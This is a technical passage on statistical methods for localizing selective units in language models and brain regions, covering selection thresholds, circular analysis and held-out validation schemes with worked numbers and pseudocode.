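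The choice of 10% is partly a matter of convenience. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog*, which compares dog and human brain scans, used 10% to get enough data from regions that might be very small in dogs. The researchers chose this cut-off before extracting any responses and later repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 1% to 100%. The multifunction localizer study offers some empirical support for a small percentage. When its researchers measured the selected voxels on separate data, selectivity was strongest in the top 10% and weak across the whole parcel.

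Some brain imaging studies allow regions to differ in size. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, for example, uses an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 within each parcel. The size differences can be informative. *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* counted voxels to measure how much face or word activation each of 61 people showed, and a percentile rule would have given everyone the same count.

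The top-percentile rule has less support in language models than in brain imaging, where there is usually separate evidence that a parcel contains the region. The active vision study built its parcels from places where people's significant activations overlapped, and kept only those in which about 60% of participants showed significant activation. Taking the top 10% inside such a parcel locates a region that other evidence suggests is there, but there is no such evidence when the rule takes the top 1% of a whole language model.

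A fixed percentage also selects different numbers of units in different models. In the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, 1% ranges from 368 units in Gemma-2B to 2,048 in LLaMA-2-13B. This is reasonable if larger models spread the same function over proportionally more units, which is an empirical question.

### One cut for the whole network or one per layer

A percentile cut can apply to all units together, as in the language localizer, or to each layer separately. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1% of each block is about 41 units, so both methods select about 1,310 units in total, but the units can be very different. Suppose that four blocks each contain 410 strongly selective units and the other 28 contain none. A cut over the whole network would take all 1,310 units from those four blocks, whereas a cut per layer would take 164 from them and 1,148 from blocks where the scores are only noise.

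The whole-network cut is better for finding where selective units are. AlKhamissi and colleagues observed, for example, that language units are distributed similarly across layers before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. A per-layer cut would have fixed that distribution in advance. The per-layer cut suits questions that hold the layer constant, such as which layer's best units predict brain activity most accurately.

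Ranking units across a whole transformer can select the same coordinate many times, because much of a unit's value carries over from one block to the next. A researcher could check for this by counting the distinct coordinates among the top 1,310 units. If there are only a few hundred, the localizer has found fewer separate signals than units.

Researchers must also decide whether to select from one end of the ranking or both. The language localizer is one-sided and keeps only positive scores, which fits the claim that the selected units respond more to language. A two-sided rule ranks units by absolute score, so it also admits units that respond more to non-words. In a network without real preferences, a two-sided p of 0.05 would again let through about 6,554 units, but half of them would prefer non-words. Two-sided selection fits the broader claim that the units distinguish language from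 non-words, so a set chosen that way should not be called "language-selective".

### The layer selectivity index

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used a significance threshold to show how selectivity varies with depth in all 18 models, but not to select units. The layer index they computed, described earlier, roughly equals the share of a layer's units that remain significant after FDR correction.

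The index is useful because, unlike a map of the top 1%, it can be near zero for every layer. An index of 0.40 in a layer of 4,096 units means that between 1,639 and 1,724 units passed.

The index barely reflects how selective those units are. With 240 stimuli, a unit with a d of 0.3 would add nearly as much to it as a unit with a d of 2. A layer in which 40% of units respond slightly more to sentences could therefore have the same index as a layer in which 40% respond to almost nothing else. The top 1% of units might include none from the first layer and come mostly from the second.

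The published description does not specify whether units that prefer non-words count, or whether the FDR correction covers each layer or the whole network. Under a whole-network correction, a layer's index would depend partly on the other layers, because many strongly selective units elsewhere would relax the threshold for all units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report how many units pass in each model, but they note that the random units in their ablation controls, drawn from outside the selected set, "may also have significant language selectivity". The top 1% may therefore be a small part of a much larger group of selective units. If so, the size of the "language network" depends more on the researchers' choice of percentage than on a boundary in the model.

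### Two significance rules from 2026

The model in *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) takes recorded speech and predicts the brain activity it would produce at about 41,000 points, called vertices, on the surface of the cortex. To test whether the model had learned where the brain processes language, Moussa and Toneva gave it 32 blocks of intact speech, each matched with an acoustically similar but unintelligible version. They ran a paired t-test at every vertex and applied a very strict threshold, keeping only vertices with q below 0.0001. The selected vertices are outputs of the model, not its internal units.

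At that threshold, the expected number of false positives is about four even if all 41,000 vertices pass. With 32 pairs, a vertex needs a t of at least 4.5 to pass in a two-sided test. The resulting map was strongly weighted towards the left hemisphere, as language responses in people usually are. A percentile cut within each hemisphere would have returned equal areas on both sides and hidden this asymmetry. Moussa and Toneva report t-values of 5.7 for the left anterior temporal cortex and 6.2 for the angular gyrus, but only 2.2 for the superior temporal region. A vertex with a t of 2.2 could not have passed, so these figures are presumably averages over whole regions.

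The 41,000 tests are also far from independent. The model builds its predictions for each of 30 brain regions from at most 115 underlying numbers, so the whole map has at most 3,450 degrees of freedom. If one of those numbers differs by chance between the 32 intact and degraded recordings, the predictions for many vertices will shift together. The strict threshold makes false positives of this kind unlikely, but a large area of significant vertices still doesn't count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

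Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, reversed the usual logic of a significance test. Their method, CeFlune, removes a concept such as parachutes from an image generator by retraining only the parts of the network that respond to it. Its units are entire linear modules, each with its own weight matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the models they tested, has 264 such modules.

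CeFlune runs the generator with a prompt for the concept and with empty text, which serves as a resting baseline. It reduces each module's activity to one number at every step of image generation and averages the curves over 60 random starting points. It then computes the Spearman correlation between each module's concept and baseline curves, which measures whether they rise and fall in the same order. A module counts as responsive to the concept if this correlation is *not* significant (p ≥ 0.05). If fewer than two modules qualify, the method adds modules with a significant negative correlation. For "parachute", it selected six modules, or 2.3% of the total.

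A non-significant correlation may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one. With 50 generation steps, a correlation of about 0.28 is significant, so a module with a correlation of 0.5 would not qualify. With ten steps, the threshold rises to about 0.65, and the same module would count as responsive. Less data therefore makes it easier for a module to be selected in CeFlune, whereas in an ordinary localizer it makes it harder for a unit to pass a significance threshold. Correcting for multiple comparisons would also select more modules, because a stricter threshold leaves more correlations non-significant. The 0.05 threshold limits how often the test wrongly excludes a module whose curves are unrelated, but not how many unresponsive modules it includes.

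A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the response. If a module's activity doubled at every step when the prompt mentioned a parachute, it would correlate perfectly with its baseline. CeFlune would therefore leave it out, although a direct test of the difference between the two curves would detect it.

The selected modules do seem to matter. After CeFlune retrained them, the concept was absent from an average of 96.8% of images across six concepts, compared with 67.1% for an equal number of random modules and 74.5% for random modules with about as many parameters. But the selection depended heavily on how many starting points were averaged. For "parachute", the modules chosen from a single starting point overlapped by an average of only 20% with those chosen from all 60, measured as the share of modules in either set that were in both. This rose to 75% with 30 starting points. A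 selection rule that required evidence of a difference, such as a correlation reliably below some stated value, would at least select fewer modules when the curves were noisy.

### Combining a percentile with other requirements

Some brain-imaging studies start with a significance threshold and relax it if the region comes out too small. In *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance*, the researchers started at p = 0.0001 and relaxed the threshold until the region had at least 20 voxels. They had to go to p = 0.01 for a few participants, and in one they could not find one of the face regions even then. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* describes a similar procedure, with steps from 0.001 to 0.05 and a minimum of 40 voxels. It found one tool region in 19 of 20 people and another in 18. Unlike a percentile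 cut-off, such a rule can select nothing, but it can also apply different significance thresholds to different people.

For a network, a researcher could instead keep the top 1% of units and then discard any below a minimum effect size. With 240 stimuli per condition and a minimum d of 0.5, a network without selective units would almost always yield an empty set. Unlike a significance threshold, this minimum does not become easier to meet when the researcher adds stimuli. However, sets from different models may differ in size, which complicates comparisons.

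A minimum effect size is not enough to rule out chance selections when there are few stimuli. With ten stories per condition, about 18,000 of 131,072 units would reach a d of 0.5 by chance, more than enough to fill the top 1%. The researcher would also need a corrected significance threshold or more stories.

Neither requirement corrects for a poorly chosen control condition, since a unit can respond strongly and reliably to something other than the property of interest. One remedy is to require each unit to pass against several controls. For the language localizer, a unit would have to respond more to sentences than to each of non-word lists, word lists, and jabberwocky. The unit's score in this conjunction is the lowest of its three t-values.

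Contrasting the target with the average of several controls is a weaker requirement than a conjunction. Suppose a unit has a mean response of 1.0 to sentences, 1.0 to word lists, 0.2 to jabberwocky and 0 to non-word lists. The controls average 0.4, so the unit appears to prefer sentences. A conjunction would exclude it because it responds just as strongly to word lists. In the study of ensemble orientation, the researchers sometimes defined an object region by contrasting intact objects with scrambled objects, houses and faces. If they used the average of the three controls, a voxel could pass without preferring objects to faces.

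A conjunction also reduces false positives, but by less than it would if the tests were independent. At p = 0.05, about 16 of 131,072 units would pass three independent tests by chance. The three tests here use the same sentences, so a unit that happens to respond strongly to those sentences is more likely to pass all three. If the four conditions have equal numbers of stimuli and equal variance, about 650 units would pass by chance. A unit that truly prefers sentences to two of the controls but not the third has up to a 5% chance of passing, so each contrast still needs its own correction for multiple comparisons.

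The conjunction may select very few units, because Fedorenko and colleagues found that the narrower contrasts were weak in the brain. Ranking units by their lowest t-value and keeping the top 1% would avoid an empty set, but it would again return 1,310 units even if none of them preferred sentences to all three controls.

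## What goes wrong when the same stimuli select and test the units

After selecting units with a cut-off, researchers usually want to show how those units respond. Measuring the responses on the same 480 strings used to select the units is the circular analysis mentioned earlier, also called double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) gave the standard account of it for brain research in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, and most of their argument also applies to networks.

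### Evidence from brain imaging

Any measurement combines a true effect with noise. The highest measurements tend to have positive noise, so on average they overstate the true effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call a selective analysis non-independent if its result would be related to the selection even in data without a real effect. They examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent selective analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 did not describe their methods well enough to tell.

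To show how large the error can be, the researchers scanned people's brains as they looked at pictures of objects. In one task the participants judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The researchers kept every voxel in the inferior temporal cortex that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then split the scanning runs into odd and even. They averaged the response patterns from the odd runs to make templates, and gave each pattern from the even runs the label of the template it most resembled. This method identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, when chance was 50%.

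The same steps gave equivalent results on numbers from a random generator. The odd and even runs were separate, but the voxel selection had used both, so it favoured voxels whose noise happened to be similar in both. When the researchers selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, the same change reduced accuracy for the task to chance and accuracy for the type of object to about 75%, which was still significant. Splitting the data therefore doesn't protect a result if an earlier step has used both halves. A network study would repeat the mistake if it used all its sentences to select units, then trained a classifier on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

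Selection can also bias a test when the selected region really is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels in which a block of 100 responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the block by contrasting A with D, with a correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels on the same data. There was no true difference between A and B, but the comparison was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulated experiments and at p < 0.01 in 9. A correct test would have given about 5 and 1. The selection found the right region, but at its edges it included voxels with high noise during condition A and excluded others with low noise.

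Kriegeskorte and colleagues say they do not think the main claims of all 57 papers are wrong, because a claim may not depend on the flawed analysis and the distortion may be small. They also note that choosing a connected block of voxels limits the error, since noise can change the shape of a block in fewer ways than it can change which voxels belong to a scattered set. A network localizer picks units one by one from anywhere in the model, so it lacks this protection.

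### The size of the error in a network

Suppose that no unit in LLaMA-3-8B has any real preference for sentences. Each unit's t-value then depends only on which strings the researcher happened to draw, and with 240 strings per condition it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of that curve starts at 2.33. The average value in this tail is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of units above it:

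mean t = 0.0267 / 0.01 ≈ 2.7.

Since d = t·√(2/n), the selected units have an average apparent d of 2.7 × 0.091, or about 0.24. On new strings, their average d would be zero, apart from sampling error.

The error is much larger with ten stimuli per condition, as in the theory-of-mind localizer. The t-distribution has thicker tails in small samples, so the mean t of the top 1% of units rises to 3.0. The conversion factor √(2/n) also rises, to 0.447, which gives an apparent d of about 1.35. The units chosen in the smaller study would therefore seem far more selective, although neither network contains any selective units.

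Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe the same problem with correlations. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables, and the correlations that reached significance by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. Only large correlations reach significance in a small sample, so a large effect there can still be a false positive.

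A stricter cut-off increases the inflation. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated smaller sets, down to the top 0.125% of units. In a network without selective units, a set that small would have a mean t of about 3.3 and an apparent d of 0.30 with 240 strings per condition. The best unit out of 131,072 would have a t of about 4.4. The same problem arises when researchers search for a location in the network instead of a set of units. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, compares 1,089 candidate locations. If their scores were all independent noise, the best would still be about 3.3 standard errors above zero. The study therefore reports results from data not used to choose the location, and compares the best location with the best one found after shuffling the labels.

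### Averages and correlated units

The inflation grows when a researcher averages all 1,310 selected units into one value per string and runs a t-test over the same strings used to select them. If the units vary independently, averaging cancels most of their variation but not the selection error, because every unit entered the set through an error in the same direction. In a network with no selective units, t would be about 2.7 × √1,310, or 96. An average correlation of 0.1 between units would reduce it to about 8, which would still look like overwhelming evidence of selectivity.

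Treating the units as the sample is worse, because the cut-off makes the selected scores similar to one another, so their average is large compared with their spread. If all units have the same standard deviation, a paired t-test over the 1,310 units gives a t of about 300. The t-values for Topo-Omni's face units do not have this problem, because the researchers selected and measured those units on different runs.

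The figure of 2.7 for the average unit assumes that the strings are independent draws, that no unit's values are so skewed that its t-value misbehaves, and that the units' scores are independent of one another. The last assumption is certainly false for a transformer. Suppose every pair of units has scores with the same correlation r across possible stimulus sets. Part of each score is then common to all units, and selection can exploit only the remainder. The expected mean t of the top 1% becomes

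2.7 × √(1 − r),

and the common part adds a random shift with a standard deviation of √r. For r = 0.1 the mean is 2.5, give or take 0.3. For r = 0.5 it is 1.9, give or take 0.7. If all units were identical there would be nothing to select, and the expected error would be zero.

In another pattern of correlation, each of the 4,096 coordinates would keep exactly the same score through all 32 blocks, so the network would have 4,096 distinct scores, each repeated 32 times. The average of the top 1% would still be about 2.7, but it would vary more than five times as much between stimulus sets. Real networks probably combine both patterns. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which re-examines neurons that earlier work had linked to false statements by language models, found that the selected neurons came from highly correlated clusters.

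A researcher can measure the error directly instead of guessing at the correlations, for example by splitting the sentences at random into pretend target and control conditions, then selecting and testing units exactly as in the main analysis. Repeating this with many random splits shows how large a t the procedure produces in that network when the conditions do not really differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend such checks on null data, but warn that an analysis can pass one and still be circular.

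### When some units really are selective

Most networks presumably contain some units that prefer sentences. Selection still exaggerates their preference, by an amount that depends on how much the units truly differ. Suppose the true values of d are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ. A unit's observed d is its true value plus a sampling error with a variance of about 2/n. The expected true value, given the observed one, is

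expected true d = observed d × τ² / (τ² + 2/n).

The fraction is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between units. The rest is chance variation, which will not recur with new strings. The invented network in the table of significance thresholds had τ = 0.2. With 240 strings per condition, the fraction is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0083), or 0.83, so a unit with an observed d of 0.6 has an expected true d of 0.50. With ten strings per condition, the fraction is 0.04 / 0.24, or 0.17, and the expected true d for the same observed value is only 0.10.

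The next table applies this to the whole top 1%.

| True differences between units | Stimuli per condition | Mean d on the stimuli used for selection | Expected mean true d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0.24 | 0 |
| None | 10 | 1.35 | 0 |
| τ = 0.2 | 240 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| τ = 0.2 | 10 | 1.48 | 0.20 |

Selecting and testing units on the same 240 strings overstates the effect by about a fifth. With ten strings, the overstatement is sevenfold, which is even more than the formula predicts. The formula assumes each unit's standard deviation is known, but ten values estimate it poorly, and selection favours units whose standard deviation was underestimated. With ten reused stimuli, the two networks in the table are also hard to tell apart, since they give 1.35 and 1.48.

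Using a strict significance threshold instead of taking the top 1% makes it unlikely that a selected unit has no preference at all, but the reported size of the preference is still too large. With 240 strings per condition, a unit with a true d of 0.3 passes the Bonferroni threshold only when chance raises its observed d above 0.46. When it passes, its observed d averages about 0.5.

The shrinkage formula could serve as a correction. A researcher can estimate τ² by subtracting 2/n from the variance of the observed d-values across all units. If most units respond slightly more to sentences than to the control stimuli, the formula should shrink each score towards the average of all units rather than zero. The formula also assumes that true selectivity follows a bell curve across units. If a network had a few thousand strongly selective units among many unselective ones, the top scores would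 need less shrinkage than the formula applies. Kriegeskorte and colleagues thought in 2009 that researchers could in principle model the distortion but would first have to develop the methods.

Statisticians call the general problem the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) considers how to estimate the true effects of the top k candidates, which may be treatments, models or model features. It describes existing methods with guarantees for the selected candidates, including data splitting, as limited to particular statistical models, low in power, or both. Data splitting reserves some data for the final estimate. For a network, the loss of power matters less than in most fields because new sentences are easy to obtain, and they give an unbiased estimate without any assumption about τ.

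*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention in a language model gathers information about a hidden variable, compares results from a selection pool of 25 items with results from 55 held-out items. Most of the findings replicated, but one secondary result lost significance. One measure for the attention module in layer 39 was slightly larger on the held-out items (0.057 against 0.044). Shrinkage is a tendency over many selected effects, so a single effect can still be larger on new data.

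### Graded controls

The simulation with conditions A to D closely resembles a common use of language localizers. Researchers who select units by comparing sentences with non-words often ask whether those units also respond more to sentences than to word lists. If they reuse the localizer sentences for this second comparison, the result is biased, even though the word lists played no part in the selection.

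A unit can get a high score by chance because its responses to the sentences happen to be high or because its responses to the non-words happen to be low. If the two conditions have equal numbers of strings and equal variances, each contributes half of the inflation on average. In a network without selective units and with 240 strings per condition, the selected units' mean response will therefore be about 0.12 standard deviations too high for sentences and 0.12 too low for non-words. Their mean response to new word lists has no such error, so the units will appear to respond more strongly to sentences than to word lists, with a d of about 0.12, although they respond equally to both.

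Selecting and testing units on the same stimuli produces a bias that is small for one unit, but averaging across units makes it look like a convincing effect. If the units have an average correlation of 0.1, a t-test comparing their averaged responses to sentences and word lists gives a t of about 4. The bias in each unit grows when there are fewer stimuli. With only ten per condition, the sentence mean of a typical selected unit is more than half a standard deviation too high.

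If a researcher added new jabberwocky sentences, the four bars would show sentences highest, non-words lowest, and word lists and jabberwocky in between. The language regions of the human brain show the same order, so the researcher could mistake a pattern caused entirely by selection error for a similarity between the network and the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this by testing on separate stimuli.

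Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, took the same precaution. They trained a language model whose units lie on a grid, selected units with 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, and measured those units' responses to the graded conditions with other stimuli. They report that the responses mostly matched the brain data, but not exactly. Using other stimuli made the comparison informative because the responses could have failed to match. If the stimuli had been reused, selection alone would have made responses highest for sentences and lowest for non-words.

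Sorting units into types can also make noise look like selectivity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated channels random responses to four conditions and assigned each channel to the condition that excited it most. When they plotted each group's average response using the same data, every group seemed strongly tuned to its own condition. A study that divided a model's units into those preferring sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and non-words would get four such groups from noise unless it measured their responses to new stimuli.

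### Does a network have any noise to overfit?

One could object that circular analysis is a problem only for noisy measurements such as brain scans, because a network's activations are practically repeatable and so there is no noise that could influence which units are selected.

The objection is right about measurement noise, since every unit would get the same score if a researcher ran the same 480 strings again. But that agreement would not show how the units respond to other strings, because any accident in the choice of strings would recur in full. Repeating the same sentences in a scanner removes part of the error because the measurement noise is new each time, but in a network only new strings can remove any of it.

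Variation between strings acts as noise in selection, as it does in p-values. Suppose a unit responds to double letters, which are equally common in English sentences and in non-words, so that it has no general preference for sentences. If the 240 chosen sentences happen to contain more double letters than the 240 non-word strings, the unit will still get a positive score, and because the network is deterministic, it will get the same score every time. Among 131,072 units that respond to all kinds of properties, some will have their scores raised by such accidents in any stimulus set. These accidents are also the only source of high scores in the relabelling control of Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

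*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) builds this view into a formal method, CUTTIE, to search for groups of units that carry information about what a network is trained to predict. The paper applies it to a network that predicts, from DNA sequences, how active the DNA is in different cell types of zebrafish embryos. CUTTIE treats the trained network as fixed and the inputs as a random sample. Its error rate is the chance of at least one false finding over repeated draws of inputs.

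CUTTIE uses one sample to train the network, a second to group correlated units, and a third to compute p-values. Only the third sample has to come from the population of interest, but the first two must be independent of the third. CUTTIE's guarantee therefore depends on keeping the inputs separate, even though the trained network is deterministic.

Because a network is deterministic, researchers can legitimately reuse the selection stimuli to describe how the units responded to them. The selected units did respond more, on average, to these 240 sentences than to these 240 non-word strings, and no new data could overturn that. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reject this defence of reuse for brain scans. They argue that a bar chart from reused data misdescribes the brain region because the bars partly reflect scanner noise. In a network, the bars accurately describe the responses to those strings.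 They become misleading when researchers write in the caption that the units "prefer sentences", which is a claim about sentences in general.

Occasionally a researcher can test every stimulus in the population. For example, there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and a researcher could run all of them to compare sums that require carrying with sums that do not. The scores would not depend on a sample of sums, so the researcher would not need to hold any out. But the researcher would still have used only one format, and units selected with "47 + 38 =" might behave differently when the problem is written in words.

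### When reuse is harmless

Reusing the selection stimuli for more than description is safe if the result is statistically independent of the selection when there is no real effect. Choosing units by position, such as all the units in block 10, meets this condition because the choice does not depend on activations. Testing on different data also meets it. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units with sentences and non-words, then measured how ablating them changed scores on separate language benchmarks, so the drop in performance is not circular in the way that a reused t-value is. Choosing the percentage of units that gives the largest drop would be circular in a new way.

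With enough stimuli, reuse also barely distorts estimates of effect size. At 10,000 strings per condition, the top 1% of units in a network without selective units have an apparent d of only 0.04. Their mean t is still 2.7, so a reader who sees only t-values would not notice that the apparent effect is smaller.

*Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that predict outcomes from networks of connections between brain regions, where the same scan determines both which connections to keep and the features for prediction. Reusing the scan has little effect when there is enough data to make errors in the connections rare, and no effect when the threshold keeps every connection or none. In between, reuse can make predictions either better or worse than an independent scan would. A localizer's error always favours the hypothesis on average for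 the contrast that selected the units, but it can go either way for other contrasts.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) defends reuse more broadly. Like Kriegeskorte and colleagues, it accepts that a researcher should not count one result both as the reason for a hypothesis and as further support for it, and it allows a second test on the same data if the second result is independent of the first. But it also argues that double dipping may invalidate theoretical conclusions without raising the rate of false positives. This is true for a unit chosen in advance, which has a 5% chance of passing a test at p = 0.05 if it has no preference, but not for units chosen by their scores. In a network without selective units, every unit in the top 1% has a t above 2.3 and would pass.

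### Why orthogonal contrasts are not enough

Researchers sometimes justify reusing the same stimuli by selecting and testing units with orthogonal contrasts. A contrast assigns a weight to each condition, and two contrasts have orthogonal weights if the products of their weights for each condition add up to zero. For example, a researcher might select units that respond strongly to conditions A and B together, with weights of 1 and 1, and then test whether they respond more to A than to B, with weights of 1 and −1. The products are 1 and −1, which add up to zero.

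Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested this on 200,000 series of random numbers, keeping the 1% with the highest A + B. In the selected series, the difference A − B was unbiased when A and B had equally many measurements, but negative when A had more. The average for B was then noisier, so a high total was more often due to chance in B than in A.

The covariance between the sum and the difference of the two means shows when this happens. If the stimuli are independent, it is

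s_A²/n_A − s_B²/n_B,

where s² is the variance of a unit's responses and n the number of stimuli in each condition. Suppose a researcher has 240 sentences and 80 non-word strings, and all responses have the same variance. The correlation between the sum and the difference is then −0.5. In a network without selective units, the top 1% by overall response would have a mean t of about −1.3 for sentences against non-words.

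The problem can also occur with equal numbers of sentences and non-words. If the standard deviation of responses is 2 for sentences and 1 for non-words, the correlation is 0.6 and the mean t is about +1.6. The variances probably differ in many units, because sentences vary in meaning and structure while non-word strings do not.

For an ordinary regression with independent errors of equal variance, Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the general condition as

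c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0,

where c_sel and c_test are the two sets of weights and X is the design matrix, which records the condition of each measurement. They extend it to measurements that are correlated over time, as in brain scans. A network that processes each string separately has no correlation over time, but related stimuli can create the same problem.

For example, a researcher might select units by comparing sentences with non-word lists, then compare word lists with jabberwocky in the same units. The two contrasts have no condition in common, so their weights are orthogonal. But if the researcher made the word lists by scrambling the localizer sentences, a sentence whose words happen to excite a unit will produce a word list that excites it too. Non-word lists made by scrambling the jabberwocky sentences create a similar link between the two controls. If a unit's responses to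 each item and its scrambled version correlate at 0.5, and the other conditions are uncorrelated, the two contrasts also correlate at 0.5. Selected units with no preference would then show a mean t of about 1.3 for word lists over jabberwocky. To avoid this, the researcher has to make the test items from material that the localizer did not use in any form.

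## Held-out validation: from leaving out a scanning run to leaving out stimuli

Researchers usually guard against circular analysis by measuring the selected units on data that were not used to select them. In brain imaging, they divide a session into runs, which are continuous stretches of scanning, and hold some of them out. The same procedure works for a network if the researcher holds out stimuli instead of runs.

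### Leaving out a run

For each person, leave-one-run-out validation has five steps:

1. Set aside one run.
2. Score every voxel in the search area on all the other runs and keep, for example, the top 10%.
3. Measure the average response of those voxels in the run set aside.
4. Repeat until each run has been set aside once, selecting the voxels afresh each time.
5. Average the measured responses.

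Every run contributes to the final measurement, but never in voxels that it helped to select. The McGovern Institute's software toolbox *SPM_SS* automates this rotation. For each run, it computes one contrast from that run alone and another from all the rest whenever the localizer contrast and the contrast of interest are not orthogonal, as when a researcher measures how strongly a region responds to the localizer's own conditions. Orthogonal contrasts can still be dependent, so splitting the data is often sensible even when the toolbox does not require it. The rotation also works with blocks of trials within a run. *How do functional localizers work?*, a guide from Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, recommends spreading the localizer over at least two runs so that the data are easy to split.

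Fedorenko and colleagues used a simpler version for their language localizer. They objected that some earlier studies had defined language regions and measured them on the same data. They aimed for eight runs per person and set aside the first for measurement, without rotating which run was held out. They excluded that run both when drawing the search areas, which they based on where the activations of 25 people overlapped, and when selecting each person's voxels within those areas. If they had excluded it only from the voxel selection, it could still have influenced that selection through the search areas. Rotation would have used more of the data for measurement and made the result less dependent on the first run, when participants were new to the task.

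All 16 regions the researchers examined responded more to sentences than to non-words in the held-out run. But three showed no significant effect when 12 new people read the stimuli, and the researchers dropped those regions. A held-out run can show that a preference is stable in the people already scanned, but it doesn't test whether other people have it. With only 12 new participants, low statistical power could also explain some of these failures.

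### An example with 357 voxels

Kunert and colleagues applied the rotation to a much subtler contrast. Nineteen Dutch speakers listened to sung sentences with either an easier relative clause ("the athlete that noticed the mistresses") or a harder one ("the athletes that the mistress noticed"). The note on the critical word was in key, out of key, or unusually loud. The researchers wanted to know whether difficult grammar and unexpected harmony interact in Broca's area, in the left inferior frontal gyrus.

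Each person heard 240 songs over two runs. The researchers used one run to score each of the 3,567 voxels in this area by how much more it responded to the harder sentences, averaged over the three kinds of melody. They kept the 357 voxels with the highest t-values and measured their responses in the other run. They then swapped the runs and averaged the two results.

Although the researchers had chosen these voxels for their response to harder sentences, that response was only marginally significant in the held-out data (F = 3.89, p < 0.1). The F-value for the whole area was 4.00, so selecting the top tenth of voxels did not make the effect more reliable. If the researchers had measured the voxels on the same run they used to select them, the effect would almost certainly have looked strong. The held-out data did show the predicted interaction, with harder sentences producing a significantly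 larger response only when the critical note was outside the key (t = 2.78, p < 0.04).

### Leaving out a subject

In leave-one-subject-out selection, which Esterman and colleagues described in 2010, the researcher runs a group analysis on everyone except one person, measures that person's responses in the resulting region, and repeats this for each participant. The method needs only one run per person, and each person's region is selected without their own data.

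Leave-one-run-out selection finds each person's own voxels. Leave-one-subject-out selection has the disadvantage of defining the region from other people's brains, which assumes that the same coordinates have the same function in everyone. Fedorenko and colleagues measured how far this assumption fails for language. They correlated activation maps from odd-numbered runs with maps from even-numbered runs, voxel by voxel within each region. The average correlation was 0.52 when both maps came from the same person and 0.10 when they came from different people. No voxel in the brain was significantly active in more than 18 of 25 participants. Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012) argue more generally for individual localizers over group averages in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*.

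Researchers can select voxels using both other people's data and the participant's own. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, the search areas come from 220 other participants, and the participant's own scan determines the top 10% of voxels within each area. The search areas are independent of the data under test, and the selection still allows for individual differences.

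### What replaces a run and a subject in a network

A network has no scanning runs, so a block of stimuli takes their place. The stimuli in the block must be new. Suppose a researcher presents n sentences R times each. If a unit's responses vary between sentences with variance s²(sentence), and between repetitions of the same sentence with variance s²(noise), the variance of its mean response is

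s²(sentence)/n + s²(noise)/(nR).

The second term can be large in a brain but is zero in a deterministic network, so a second "run" with the same sentences would be an exact copy of the first. Switching on dropout, which disables random units during processing, would make the runs differ, but it would test whether the scores hold up under dropout rather than whether they hold for other sentences.

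Splitting by time also has no purpose for a network that processes each string separately. Neighbouring trials in a scanner share slow signal drifts, which is one reason to keep runs whole. The network has no such drift, so stimulus order does not matter, and only the content of the stimuli can link the two sides of a split.

The nearest equivalent of another subject is another model, or the same architecture trained from a different random seed. Leave-one-subject-out selection cannot transfer the units themselves, because coordinates in the two models do not correspond, even if only the seed differs. Reordering a transformer's coordinates consistently throughout its weights leaves the output unchanged, so there is no reason for the same function to end up at the same coordinate in two training runs.

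Less specific choices do transfer between models. A researcher could use nine models to find the range of depths where language units are most common, then select units within that range in a tenth model, much as brain researchers define one person's search areas from other people's data. Testing several models this way shows whether the procedure works in models that did not influence its design, whereas a held-out block of sentences shows only whether one model's units respond the same way to new sentences.

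### K-fold and leave-one-item-out selection

K-fold selection divides the stimuli into K parts, called folds, and leaves out one at a time. In pseudocode, for the language localizer:

```
K-FOLD SELECTION
record the magnitude of every unit's activation for every stimulus
divide the stimuli into K folds, each with targets and controls
for each fold k:
    training stimuli = all stimuli outside fold k
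    for each unit, using the training stimuli only:
        score = Welch t, targets against controls
        m, s  = mean and standard deviation
    S[k] = the 1% of units with the highest scores
    for each stimulus i in fold k:
        response[i] = average of (magnitude - m) / s over the units in S[k]
    difference[k] = mean response to targets - mean response to controls
result = average of difference[k] over all folds
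```

Dividing by s stops a few units with very large activations from dominating the average. The means and standard deviations come from the training stimuli, so the held-out stimuli affect only the final measurement.

Leave-one-item-out selection takes this to its limit. Here an item is one target and one control, so that every fold yields a difference:

```
LEAVE-ONE-ITEM-OUT SELECTION
for each item i:
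    S[i] = the top 1% of units, scored on all items except i
    difference[i] = response of S[i] to target i - response of S[i] to control i
result = average of difference[i] over all items
```

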